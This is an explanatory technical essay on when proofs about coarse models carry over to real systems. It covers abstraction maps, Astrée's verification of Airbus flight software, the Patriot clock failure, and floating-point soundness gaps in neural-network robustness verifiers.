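# When proofs about a coarse model hold for the physical system beneath it

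## What it means for a coarse description to be sound

Abstraction means describing a system while leaving out some of its detail. A programmer reasons about a program and ignores the chip, a physicist treats a gas as a continuous fluid, and an AI researcher studies an agent inside a modelled world. Proofs tend to be feasible only for the simpler description, since the detailed one usually has too many states to search. But people depend on the detailed system, and a theorem about the simple description applies to it only if the two are related in the right way.

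Take two descriptions of one system. The more detailed is the *fine level* and the less detailed the *coarse level*; a system may have many levels, so a program is coarse beside its circuit and fine beside a flowchart. An *abstraction map*, written α, sends each fine state x to the coarse state α(x) that describes it. Let F move the fine system forward by one step and let G do the same for the coarse model. The *commuting condition* is

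α(F(x)) = G(α(x)) for every fine state x.

The condition is that stepping the fine system and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting first and then stepping the coarse model. If it holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, by repetition. Causal abstraction requires a similar agreement when someone sets a variable from outside.

Useful abstractions seldom meet this condition, because a coarse state groups together fine states that later behave differently. The usual solution is to let G return a set of possible next states and require only that the set contain the true one: α(F(x)) ∈ G(α(x)). If the coarse model also includes every possible starting state, it is an *over-approximation*: it allows every behaviour the fine system has, and possibly more. *Refinement* applies the same idea to whole histories. A fine model refines a coarse one when α(runs of the fine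 model) ⊆ runs of the coarse model. Abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis, builds the relation between fine and coarse descriptions from a pair of maps called a Galois connection.

A coarse model is *sound* for some kind of property if every property φ of that kind that can be proved of the model also holds for the fine system. In symbols, coarse ⊨ φ implies fine ⊨ φ, where ⊨ means "satisfies". An unsound model gives false assurance. The model is *complete* if the converse also holds, so that every such property of the fine system can be proved in the coarse model. An incomplete model gives false alarms, because it can fail to prove a property that the fine system has.

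### A tank with a crude gauge

Suppose a tank is 90 cm deep. Once a minute, a controller reads a gauge that shows only low (under 30 cm), middle (30 to 60 cm) or high (60 to 90 cm). On low or middle, the controller runs a pump that raises the water by 35 cm during the next minute. On high, it opens a drain that lowers the water by 35 cm. The fine state is the water depth, and the coarse state is the gauge reading, with an extra "overflow" state for water that rises past 90 cm.

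Suppose an engineer builds the coarse model by testing only the midpoint of each band. Water at 15 cm goes to 50 cm, water at 45 cm goes to 80 cm, and water at 75 cm goes to 40 cm. In the model, then, low leads to middle, middle leads to high, and high leads back to middle. No transition leads to overflow, so "the tank never overflows" is a theorem of this model.

If the real tank starts at 22 cm, it stands at 57 cm after one minute and would stand at 92 cm after two, which is over the rim. The commuting condition fails at 57 cm, where the fine step leads to overflow and the coarse step to high. The deduction is valid, but the model lacks a transition. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists missing transitions among four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders. The others are failing to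 cover all the fine states, deleting awkward behaviour without proving that this is safe, and mistranslating the specification (the formal statement of what the system must or must not do).

The repair is to allow every transition that at least one fine state can make. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) define their most accurate coarse model this way in *Model Checking and Abstraction*.

| Reading | Depth now (cm) | Depth a minute later | Midpoint model | Repaired model |
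|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0 to 30 | 35 to 65 | middle | middle or high |
| middle | 30 to 60 | 65 to 95 | high | high or overflow |
| high | 60 to 90 | 25 to 55 | middle | low or middle |

The model now allows overflow to follow middle, so the false theorem that the tank never overflows no longer follows from it. Making the theorem true requires changing the tank. If the pump adds 30 cm a minute instead of 35, low leads only to middle and middle leads only to high. No path then reaches overflow, and the proof holds for every starting depth up to the rim.

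The repair introduces false alarms. If the tank with the 35 cm pump always starts empty, its depth runs 0, 35, 70, 35, 70 and so on, and it never spills. The repaired model still contains the path from low to middle to overflow. Narrower bands remove this false alarm, because depths under 20 lead to the band from 30 to 55, which leads to the band from 65 to 90, which leads back to the band from 30 to 55. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates the procedure. It takes a path on which the coarse model fails, checks whether any fine run follows it, and splits coarse states if none does.

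### Which properties carry down

An over-approximation is sound for properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens" because α maps every fine run to a run of the coarse model. If some fine run reached overflow, its image would be a coarse run that reaches overflow, so a search that finds no such coarse run rules out the fine one too. The coarse statement must be at least as strict as the fine one. If the tank's rim were at 85 cm, inside the high band, a sound proof would have to show that the gauge never reads high.

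A proof that something good can happen in the coarse model does not carry over to the fine system, because the path that makes it true may exist only in the coarse model. Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *On Abstraction in Software Verification*, give a program whose loop continues as long as a number n is nonzero or a flag b is true. Nothing in the program ever clears the flag, so it runs forever. A coarse version that omits b can leave the loop and terminate once n reaches zero. For questions of this kind, *Combinatorial Abstractions of Dynamical Systems* (2013) suggests an under-approximation, a coarse model that contains only behaviour the fine system has.

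Claims that something good will eventually happen are harder to prove with a coarse model. Clarke and colleagues prove that any property in their logic that concerns all paths, such as "on every path the tank eventually reads low", carries over from the coarse model to the system beneath it, but over-approximations seldom satisfy such claims. In the tank with the 30 cm pump, each round of filling and draining lowers the water by a net 5 cm, so it always returns to low eventually. The coarse model doesn't track the 5 cm loss, so it allows the water to alternate between middle and high forever. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) notes that unrealistic runs of this sort mainly interfere with checks that something good eventually happens. Modellers then have to add an assumption that excludes the loop and justify it separately.

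A coarse model can also hide a deadlock, which can make a theorem proved in the model false for the physical system. Suppose the controller crashes whenever the depth is exactly 45 cm. The tank can still leave the middle band from other depths, so the coarse model leaves it too. We can then prove in the model that the tank will reach high, even though a tank at 45 cm stays there. Clarke and colleagues point out that ruling out such deadlocks requires a separate and stronger proof of progress.

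### Exact, approximate, limiting and statistical links

The remainder of a sum or product on division by m depends only on the remainders of the numbers being added or multiplied, so the commuting condition holds exactly for these operations. Clarke and colleagues used this to verify a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers and was too large to check directly. They checked it modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these share a factor, and their product, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output. The whole verification took just under half an hour of computing time. A circuit that always signalled "overflow" would also have met the specification, so they ruled this out with another abstraction, which kept only the number of binary digits in each factor. They found that requiring exactness generally allows very little simplification.

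Physical models usually come with an error instead. The *abstraction error* e is the largest distance, over all fine states, between α(F(x)) and G(α(x)). A small e for one step does not by itself mean a small error later, because each step also acts on the error already there. Suppose G stretches the distance between any two coarse states by at most a factor L. Let dₙ be the distance after n steps between the coarse model's state and the abstracted fine state, with d₀ = 0. The next step adds a fresh error of at most e and stretches the old one by at most L:

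dₙ₊₁ ≤ e + L·dₙ.

So d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ e + Le, and after n steps

dₙ ≤ e(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply ne when L = 1. Take e = 0.01 and n = 50. For L = 1.1 the bound is about 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. For L = 1 it is 0.5. For L = 0.9 it stays below 0.1 however long the run, because the system shrinks old errors faster than new ones accumulate. The bound is a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel, but a proof cannot count on that.

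A proof can still use such a link if it leaves a margin. If the level in the coarse tank stays below the rim by more than the bound, the level in the fine tank also stays below the rim. In principle, using a finite model here loses very little precision. *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) proves, under an assumption on the control system, that for any two different error margins, however close together, some finite model allows everything the system can do within the smaller margin and nothing outside the larger.

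In other cases the error vanishes only as some quantity grows without limit or shrinks towards zero. If water leaks from a tank at an hourly rate equal to the amount present, 36.8 per cent remains after an hour. A model that updates the amount ten times an hour gives 34.9 per cent, and one that updates it a hundred times gives 36.6. A theorem that these answers converge to the true value doesn't bound the error for any particular number of updates unless it is joined by a proof of how fast they converge.

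A statistical link holds for most states, or with high probability. Peper and colleagues describe a method that builds the coarse transitions from sampled fine states and attaches a "probably approximately correct" certificate, a bound on how much the samples are likely to have missed. In the tank with the 35 cm pump, only depths between 55 and 60 cm, a sixth of the middle band, lead from middle to overflow. Ten random samples miss all of these depths about 16 per cent of the time, and fifty miss them about once in 9,000 tries. Those figures assume that the tank's depths are spread as evenly as the samples. If someone refills the tank to 22 cm every morning, it reaches 57 cm every morning, which is within the range that leads to overflow.

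### The gap below the lowest model

Mathematics can settle whether the connections described so far hold, because they are all between formal descriptions. But the proof about the safer tank also relies on a measured fill rate of 30 cm a minute. If wear or a change in supply pressure raises the rate to 34, a tank at 57 cm spills, even though every step of the proof is correct. An engineer could model the motor and derive the flow from its voltage, but then the voltage would have to be measured. Only evidence can show whether the lowest-level model fits the physical system. Engineers therefore distinguish *verification*, which checks a model against its specification, from *validation*, which tests whether the model fits the world.

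Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, gave the distinction its best-known form in computing. Smith drew program, model and world as three boxes in a row. He argued that program verification concerns only the relation between program and model, and that there was no theory of the relation between model and world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. If someone had proved the warning system correct, the proof would have used a model that left out the moon. Simulation does not solve this problem, because it uses the same model.

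Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" between a program and a specification instead of "correctness", because the specification can be wrong too. For example, a specification that asks for two numbers whose product is 14 allows a program to return 1 and 14, even if its writer didn't want 1 as an answer. If the specification is changed to exclude 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

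Smith worried mostly about the environment, while James Fetzer, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), worried about the computer itself. Fetzer argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is part of a causal process, which they can know only by experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

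The replies were angry, but the substantive one was that all applied mathematics is like this, since nobody can prove from axioms that a bridge will stand. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, argued that if the model fits closely enough, the theorem corresponds to a fact about the world. That fit can rarely be proved, but there can be excellent evidence for it. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most in this respect, since people build the machines and know how they work. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, likewise called verification "just another branch of applied mathematics", and distinguished two specifications for a program that directs landings at an airport. One relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and proving it requires only the program text and the rules of the language. The other requires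 that the aircraft land safely, which depends on sensors, radio links, pilots following instructions and there being no aircraft outside the system.

This answers Fetzer better than it answers Smith. Barwise conceded that modelling the computer is easy compared with modelling its users and surroundings, and that many faults come from situations nobody anticipated. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, found that Smith overstated his case in writing that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. A count of the oranges in a bowl ignores nearly everything about them and is still exactly right. Leaving something out is harmless when the property in question does not depend on it, but in the moon example the property did.

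Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the question is whether anyone had claimed more for it. *Editorial Process Verification*, a protest letter to the journal, denied that an absolute guarantee was ever the aim. The record is mixed. McCarthy's own draft gives the field's goal as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". Barwise quoted Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, as holding that all the consequences of executing a program follow in principle from its text. A reader pointed out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" might mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that Hoare's claim holds only if it means the model.

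Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether, but is just as doubtful about relying on tests alone. An experienced motorist can learn a good deal from a short drive about how a car will handle on roads not yet tried. But software can behave perfectly in every test and still fail on one particular input, like a car that explodes when exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

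## Flight-control software checked by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, unlike a test, covers all of a program's inputs at once by calculating with sets of values instead of single values. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the theory in 1977. Its best-known industrial product is Astrée, an analyser that in 2003 proved the Airbus A340's main flight-control program free of division by zero, overflow and similar faults.

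### Calculating with intervals

The fine level here is the program as a collection of states, each recording the next instruction and the value of every variable. The analyst wants to know the set of states that some run can reach, since a fault is impossible if no reachable state leads to it. No algorithm can compute this set for every program. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues explain in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that on infinitely many programs, any automatic analyser will give a wrong answer, give no definite answer or fail to stop. Designers of abstract interpreters accept indefinite answers to exclude wrong answers and analyses that never stop.

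At the coarse level, a simpler description represents each set of states. The available descriptions make up an *abstract domain*. In the interval domain, a description gives the lowest and highest value of each variable. The abstraction map α took one state at a time in the tank example, but here it takes a set of fine states. For instance, α({1, 4, 6}) = [1, 6]. The *concretisation* function γ returns every state a description allows, so for whole numbers γ([1, 6]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Applying α and then γ keeps all the original states and adds 2, 3 and 5.

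The two functions form a *Galois connection* if, for every set X of fine states and every description A,

α(X) ⊑ A if and only if X ⊆ γ(A),

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". Two facts follow. Putting α(X) in place of A makes the left side true, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)), and abstraction never drops a state. And if A is any description that covers X, the right side is true, so α(X) is at least as precise as A. In other words, α(X) is the best description of X that the domain has. Some useful domains have no best descriptions: Bertrane and colleagues give the example of a disc, which has no tightest enclosing polygon. Analysers can still use such domains, but they rely on γ alone.

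Every operation in the program also needs a coarse counterpart. Let F be the effect of an operation on sets of fine states and F♯ its counterpart on descriptions. F♯ is sound if

F(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F♯(A)) for every description A.

The rule for adding intervals, [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], is sound. A chain of sound operations is also sound, so a designer can prove soundness once for each operation and rely on it for every program built from those operations.

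The stronger condition α(F(X)) = F♯(α(X)) is the commuting condition applied to sets. An operation that meets it loses no precision beyond what the description already lost. Whether it holds depends on the domain and the operation. For example, if the domain records only signs, it holds for multiplication but not for addition, since a positive number plus a negative one can have either sign.

### A short loop by hand

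Bertrane and colleagues work through a loop that starts at 1 and counts up by twos while the value is below 100. The version here adds a division and a write to an array t, which has 100 cells numbered 0 to 99.

```
x = 1
while x < 100:
    t[x] = 0
    x = x + 2
y = 1 / (x - 100)
```

Let X be the interval of values that x can have when the loop body begins. Either x has its starting value of 1, or it has come round from an earlier pass, gained 2 and passed the test again. So

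X = [1, 1] ∪ ((X + 2) ∩ (−∞, 99]),

where ∪ stands for the smallest interval that covers both parts. A solution is a *fixed point*, an interval that another pass leaves unchanged. In fact, any interval that another pass doesn't enlarge will do. It contains the starting value, and if it contains x on one pass it contains x on the next, so by induction it contains x on every pass.

Repeated substitution gives [1, 1], then [1, 3], then [1, 5], and takes fifty rounds to settle. It would never settle without the test in the loop. The Cousots' remedy is *widening*, which compares two successive rounds and makes any bound that is still changing infinite. *Narrowing* then replaces an infinite bound with a finite one if another pass finds one.

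| Interval so far | Result of another pass | Action |
|---|---|---|
| none | [1, 1] | start with [1, 1] |
| [1, 1] | [1, 3] | upper bound moved, so widen to [1, +∞) |
| [1, +∞) | [1, 99] | fits inside, so narrow to [1, 99] |
| [1, 99] | [1, 99] | stop |

The value of x is between 1 and 99 whenever the loop body runs, which proves that every write to t[x] stays inside the array.

The analyser reports a possible division by zero. The last pass leaves x at 101 or less, and x must be at least 100 to leave the loop, so the analyser has x in [100, 101] and the divisor y = x − 100 in [0, 1], which includes zero. The alarm is false because x is always odd, so it leaves the loop at exactly 101 and y is 1. Intervals can't represent the fact that x is odd. If a second domain tracks odd and even numbers alongside the intervals, only 101 remains and the alarm disappears. Much of the work on Astrée consisted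 of finding properties that the existing domains could not express and adding domains that could.

### What Astrée proved about Airbus code

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* dates the A340 result to November 2003. Astrée analyzed the program's 132,000 lines of C in an hour and twenty minutes on a PC, using 300 megabytes of memory and raising no false alarms. The developers then extended Astrée to the A380's flight-control code, and Airbus began using the analyzer shortly before that aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

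The specification was that no run-time error can occur. Such errors include dividing by zero, reading outside an array, overflowing a number's range and anything else that the C standard leaves undefined. Nobody has to write this specification for each program and risk mistranslating the requirements, but it covers only a small part of what an aircraft needs. For example, a program that always moved the rudder the wrong way could satisfy it. Souyris and Delmas, who applied Astrée at Airbus, state in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that freedom from run-time errors does not make a program safe.

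The main difficulty was eliminating false alarms. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) started with an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on their main program, also of 132,000 lines, and reduced them to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the code. To develop the tool, they chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that they could presume each alarm was false and trace it to a weakness in the analysis. They estimated that if 5 per cent of the checks on a program of a few hundred thousand lines gave false alarms, engineers would need several person-years to dismiss them by hand.

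Digital filters caused many of the alarms. A filter smooths a signal by mixing each new reading with its own recent outputs. In the simplified form that Blanchet and colleagues treat, the next output is

X′ = aX − bY + t,

where X is the last output, Y is the one before it and t comes from the input. Take a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, and let t lie between −1 and 1. If all the analyser has is that X and Y both lie between −M and M, the next output could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which exceeds M whatever M is. So no finite interval is stable. Widening runs to infinity and the analyser reports an overflow. But the calculation assumes that the output can swing from −M to M in a single step, and the real filter never does this at its extremes.

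An ellipse can exclude those impossible combinations. Blanchet and colleagues built a domain of constraints of the form X² − aXY + bY² ≤ r². They showed that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, one step of the filter in exact arithmetic turns r into at most √b·r + T, where T is the largest absolute value of t. This has the same form as the error bound dₙ₊₁ ≤ e + L·dₙ, with √b as the stretching factor. Here √b = √0.7, so each step multiplies r by about 0.84 before adding at most T, and r never needs to exceed T/(1 − √b), or about 6.1. The output therefore stays between −13.8 and 13.8.

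That argument is about real numbers, but the aircraft's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. An example program from École Normale Supérieure adds 1 to 1,125,899,973,951,488, separately subtracts 1 from it, stores both results at lower precision and prints their difference. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. To be sound, Astrée has to allow for the worst rounding error in each operation, including each step of the filter. It also does its own calculations in floating point, so it has to round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up.

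Counters needed another special domain. A counter that goes up at most once per clock cycle will eventually overflow if the program runs forever, and an analyser without a time limit has to report the overflow. Blanchet and colleagues had the user supply the system's maximum operating time, and related each counter to the number of cycles so far.

Souyris and Delmas tested whether engineers outside the research group could do this work. Their program had about 200,000 lines and took six hours to analyse. The first run gave 467 alarms. Changing how often the analyser applied widening reduced these to 327, and changing one interpolation function reduced them to 11. The function divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The entries were always more than 1 apart, but the analyser had only a range for the position in the table, so it treated the two entries as unrelated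 and could not rule out a difference of zero. Making it treat each position separately fixed this.

Some of the last 11 alarms were genuine. Delmas and Souyris's paper *Astrée* describes one of them, in code that checks two hardware registers and then divides by their sum. The hardware can change the registers between the check and the division, so the sum can be zero.

### What the proof assumes

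The proof covers every run of the C program, provided that the following hold:

- Each input stays within the range that the engineers declared for it. They can avoid relying on a sensor by declaring the full range that its register can hold, at the risk of more false alarms.
- The program doesn't run too long. Delmas and Souyris declared a limit of 3,600,000 cycles of the main loop, which is ten hours if a cycle takes 10 milliseconds.
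- The stand-ins for missing code are right. The Airbus engineers rewrote or removed some assembly-language functions, and described sine and cosine to the analyser only as functions that return something between −1 and 1.
- The analyser and the compiler give C the same meaning, down to the size of an integer.
- Arithmetic follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point numbers. Blanchet and colleagues note that the compiler must not merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, because the merged instruction can round differently.
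- The compiler translates correctly, the processor executes what it is given, and each cycle finishes before the next clock tick. Other tools check the timing.

After reporting a possible error, Astrée continues its analysis as if the error had not happened. Delmas and Souyris describe a program that might write outside a four-cell array and then divides by a variable x, which holds 1. Astrée warns about the write but not the division, although in a real run the stray write could set x to zero. A genuine alarm can therefore leave other errors unreported, so engineers can't treat the rest of the program as proved until they have resolved every alarm.

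A verified compiler removes one of these assumptions. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, came after the A340 proof. It has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves only in ways the C source allows, as long as the source never does anything that C leaves undefined. This is a refinement in which C is the coarse level and assembly the fine one. Astrée sets out to prove that the source meets this same condition. If both tools use the same meaning of C, their results together show that the assembly code is also free of run-time errors. Engineers still have to trust the assembler and linker, which turn the code into the final binary, and the processor, which can have its own faults and leaks. CompCert's theorem doesn't cover timing either.

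The analyser is a program too, and a mistake in it could hide an error in the software it checks. Researchers have therefore built analysers with machine-checked proofs of soundness, and Darais and Van Horn (2018) single out Verasco, part of the CompCert project. They also warn that the proof may still go through if a designer gets both the analyser and the definition of soundness wrong. Their method reduces this risk by starting from α and γ and deriving each coarse operation as α∘F∘γ, which concretises, runs the fine operation F and abstracts again. The proof assistant Agda checks every step.

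### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The General Accounting Office investigated at Congress's request, and its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to the way the system's computer converted time.

The Patriot system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no finite binary expansion, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only an approximation. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the error was about a third of a second.

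| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift reported by GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The shift is the distance between the Scud and the centre of the range gate, the region of sky where the radar looks for it next. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. The last column uses this lower speed. At either speed, the centre of the range gate was more than half a kilometre from the Scud. According to GAO, the system could no longer track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running.

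The failure came from rounding error combined with an incomplete software update. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, the difference between them is too small by the same proportion, which is negligible. Skeel found that when programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but didn't use it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result and made the system less precise than before the update.

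After n ticks, the accurate conversion gives about 0.1n seconds and the old one gives 0.1n × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), so they differ by 0.1n × 2⁻²⁰. For n up to 3,600,000, a rounding-aware analysis would have reported an error of between 0 and 0.3433 seconds. Plain intervals would give a useless range of −360,000 to 360,000 seconds, because they only record that each time lies between 0 and 360,000. The analyser has to track that both times come from the same n. Astrée does something similar when it rewrites x − 0.2x as 0.8x before computing an interval.

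Astrée's standard checks would still have raised no alarm, because a time that is off by a third of a second causes no overflow. An engineer would have needed to add an accuracy requirement or use a tool such as Fluctuat, which Souyris and Delmas describe as computing safe bounds on rounding errors. The Patriot software was also written in assembly language, while these tools analyze C.

The result of the analysis would also have depended on the declared running time. The Patriot's designers expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, and for 8 hours the analysis would have given an error of 0.0275 seconds, small enough for the radar to keep tracking. That result would have been correct, but it would not have applied at Dhahran, where the battery had been running for over 100 hours. There are 3,600,000 ticks in 100 hours, which happens to be the limit on cycles that Delmas and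 Souyris declared for their Airbus program.

An analysis would have given the Army the formula it lacked, linking running time to error. On 11 February, Israeli data had shown the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after 8 hours. GAO found that Army officials corrected the software but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Even a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

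### Fewer false alarms, and models of physical systems

Larger programs have remained difficult to analyse. The French research funding agency, ANR, describes a successor to Astrée for programs whose tasks run asynchronously. After four years of work, the tool could analyse all of a 1.6-million-line Airbus program, but it still raised many alarms.

Theorists have meanwhile looked for ways to tell real alarms from false ones. In principle, a designer can always refine a domain until it gives no false alarms, but Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, point out that the refined domain is often far too detailed to be useful, and may be the fine level itself. They aim instead for *local completeness*, which requires full precision only on the states that a particular analysis passes through.

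Their method searches for starting states from which a property fails. It produces a set Q such that

Q ⊆ true counterexamples ⊆ γ(α(Q)).

Everything in Q is a real counterexample, so if Q contains anything, the property is false. If Q is empty, then so is γ(α(Q)), and the property is proved. When the domain is too coarse for the proof to work, the point where it fails indicates what to add. In one model of cars at a traffic light, drivers who see green are always driving at the next step. The analysis still raises a false alarm, because no description in the domain covers exactly the two states in which the light is green. Adding that description, and its overlaps with the existing ones, removes the alarm. The guarantee is stronger than Astrée's, but a proof attempt can fail and need a new domain before it gives any answer.

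Jarus, Sedigh Sarvestani and Hurson (2019) apply the theory to physical systems in *Formalizing Cyber–Physical System Model Transformation via Abstract Interpretation*. Engineers who design a power grid use several models of it, perhaps one for reliability and one for power flow, and the models can contradict each other. In the paper's example, one model connects two power lines in parallel and the other connects them in series. Jarus and colleagues treat the known properties of the grid as the fine level and each kind of model as a coarse level, with a Galois connection between them. To turn one model into another, an engineer concretises the first into properties and abstracts those into the second. They prove that a correct model yields correct properties, and that every model abstracted from correct properties is also correct.

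Jarus and colleagues take the designer's constraints, such as the tank's measured fill rate, as given. If the designer lists a component's reliability as at least 0.8 when it is really 0.7, the error passes into every model that depends on that figure.

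## Neural networks proved robust in exact arithmetic

Astrée allows for the worst rounding error in every operation, but most neural-network verifiers assume that the network computes in exact real arithmetic. The coarse level is the network as a mathematical function, and the fine level is the program that computes it in floating point. Their outputs usually differ only slightly, but whoever supplies the network can make the difference large.

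### The robustness problem

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and in the most common design replaces a negative total with zero.

Classifiers often change their answer after a change to the image that no person would notice. A network is *robust* at an input c, within a radius ε, if

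‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies label(x) = label(c).

The distance ‖x − c‖ can be the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line distance. Testing can't cover every x. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image can stay as it is or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images to try, a number with 375 digits. A verifier tries to cover them all at once, usually by proving that the *margin*, the score of c's label minus the score of any rival, stays positive. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that this problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, so no known method is fast in every case.

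*Interval bound propagation* applies the interval calculation from the flight-control case one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons, which give the scores for labels A and B:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂), B = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 1) the scores are 2 and 0, so the label is A. The table shows the bounds when each input can move by up to 0.3 or 0.6.

| Quantity | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.6 |
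|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | [0.7, 1.3] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| A | [1.4, 2.6] | [0.8, 3.2] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [−0.6, 0.6] | [−1.2, 1.2] |
| B | [0, 0.6] | [0, 1.2] |
| margin A − B | [0.8, 2.6] | [−0.4, 3.2] |

At radius 0.3 the margin is at least 0.8, which proves robustness. At radius 0.6 the proof fails because the lower bound on the margin is −0.4, although the true margin is still at least 0.8. The bound is too low because it pairs the smallest A, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest B, which needs x₁ = 1.6. Splitting the range of x₁ at 1 raises the bound to at least 0.2 on each half, so the proof succeeds. Leading verifiers combine such splitting with bounds tighter than intervals. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2026.

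### Why the order of additions matters

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The result of a calculation can depend on precision as well as the order of operations. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, which is exactly 1, comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

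A neuron that reads a whole 28-by-28 image adds 784 products. Software often divides such a sum among many processors and combines the partial results. The division can change with the chip, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of images the network handles at once. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check networks run by someone else, also lists scheduling and the merging of operations as sources of variation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that some counterexamples gave different outputs on different hardware, so an input that broke the specification on one machine might not break it on another.

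Rounding can also make a theorem about a single operation false. Some networks use the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases over the real numbers. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic the function gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness for a verifier. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its bounds always contain the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It has *practical soundness* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, including when the order of operations varies from run to run. They prove that achieving theoretical soundness through interval analysis or its variants,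 the usual methods, does not guarantee practical soundness.

The sum above shows how this happens. Suppose a verifier calculates with 64-bit intervals and rounds their bounds outwards, as Astrée does. If it subtracts first, it gets [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. A deployed network that adds first returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier also adds first, it gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains the deployed result. The interval always contains the deployed result when verifier and network use the same order and precision, because rounding to nearest never goes below rounding down or above rounding up. Extra precision in the verifier can make its interval miss the network's result. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, a 64-bit verifier gets exactly [1, 1], but a 32-bit network that adds from left to right returns 0.

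A network can contain a neuron that computes such a sum and use the result as a switch. In exact arithmetic the switch is always 1, so a verifier based on exact values checks only the network's behaviour for that value. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. With the same weights and test data, one network was 98.11 per cent accurate in one environment and 0.11 per cent accurate in another. The researchers tested several well-known verifiers on networks of this kind, and none was sound on the precision test or the hardest ordering test.

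They also argue that practical soundness takes far more computation. Three numbers can be added in 3 orders, counting only which partial sums get combined, but ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425. A verifier can't check the orders one by one for a neuron with hundreds of inputs.

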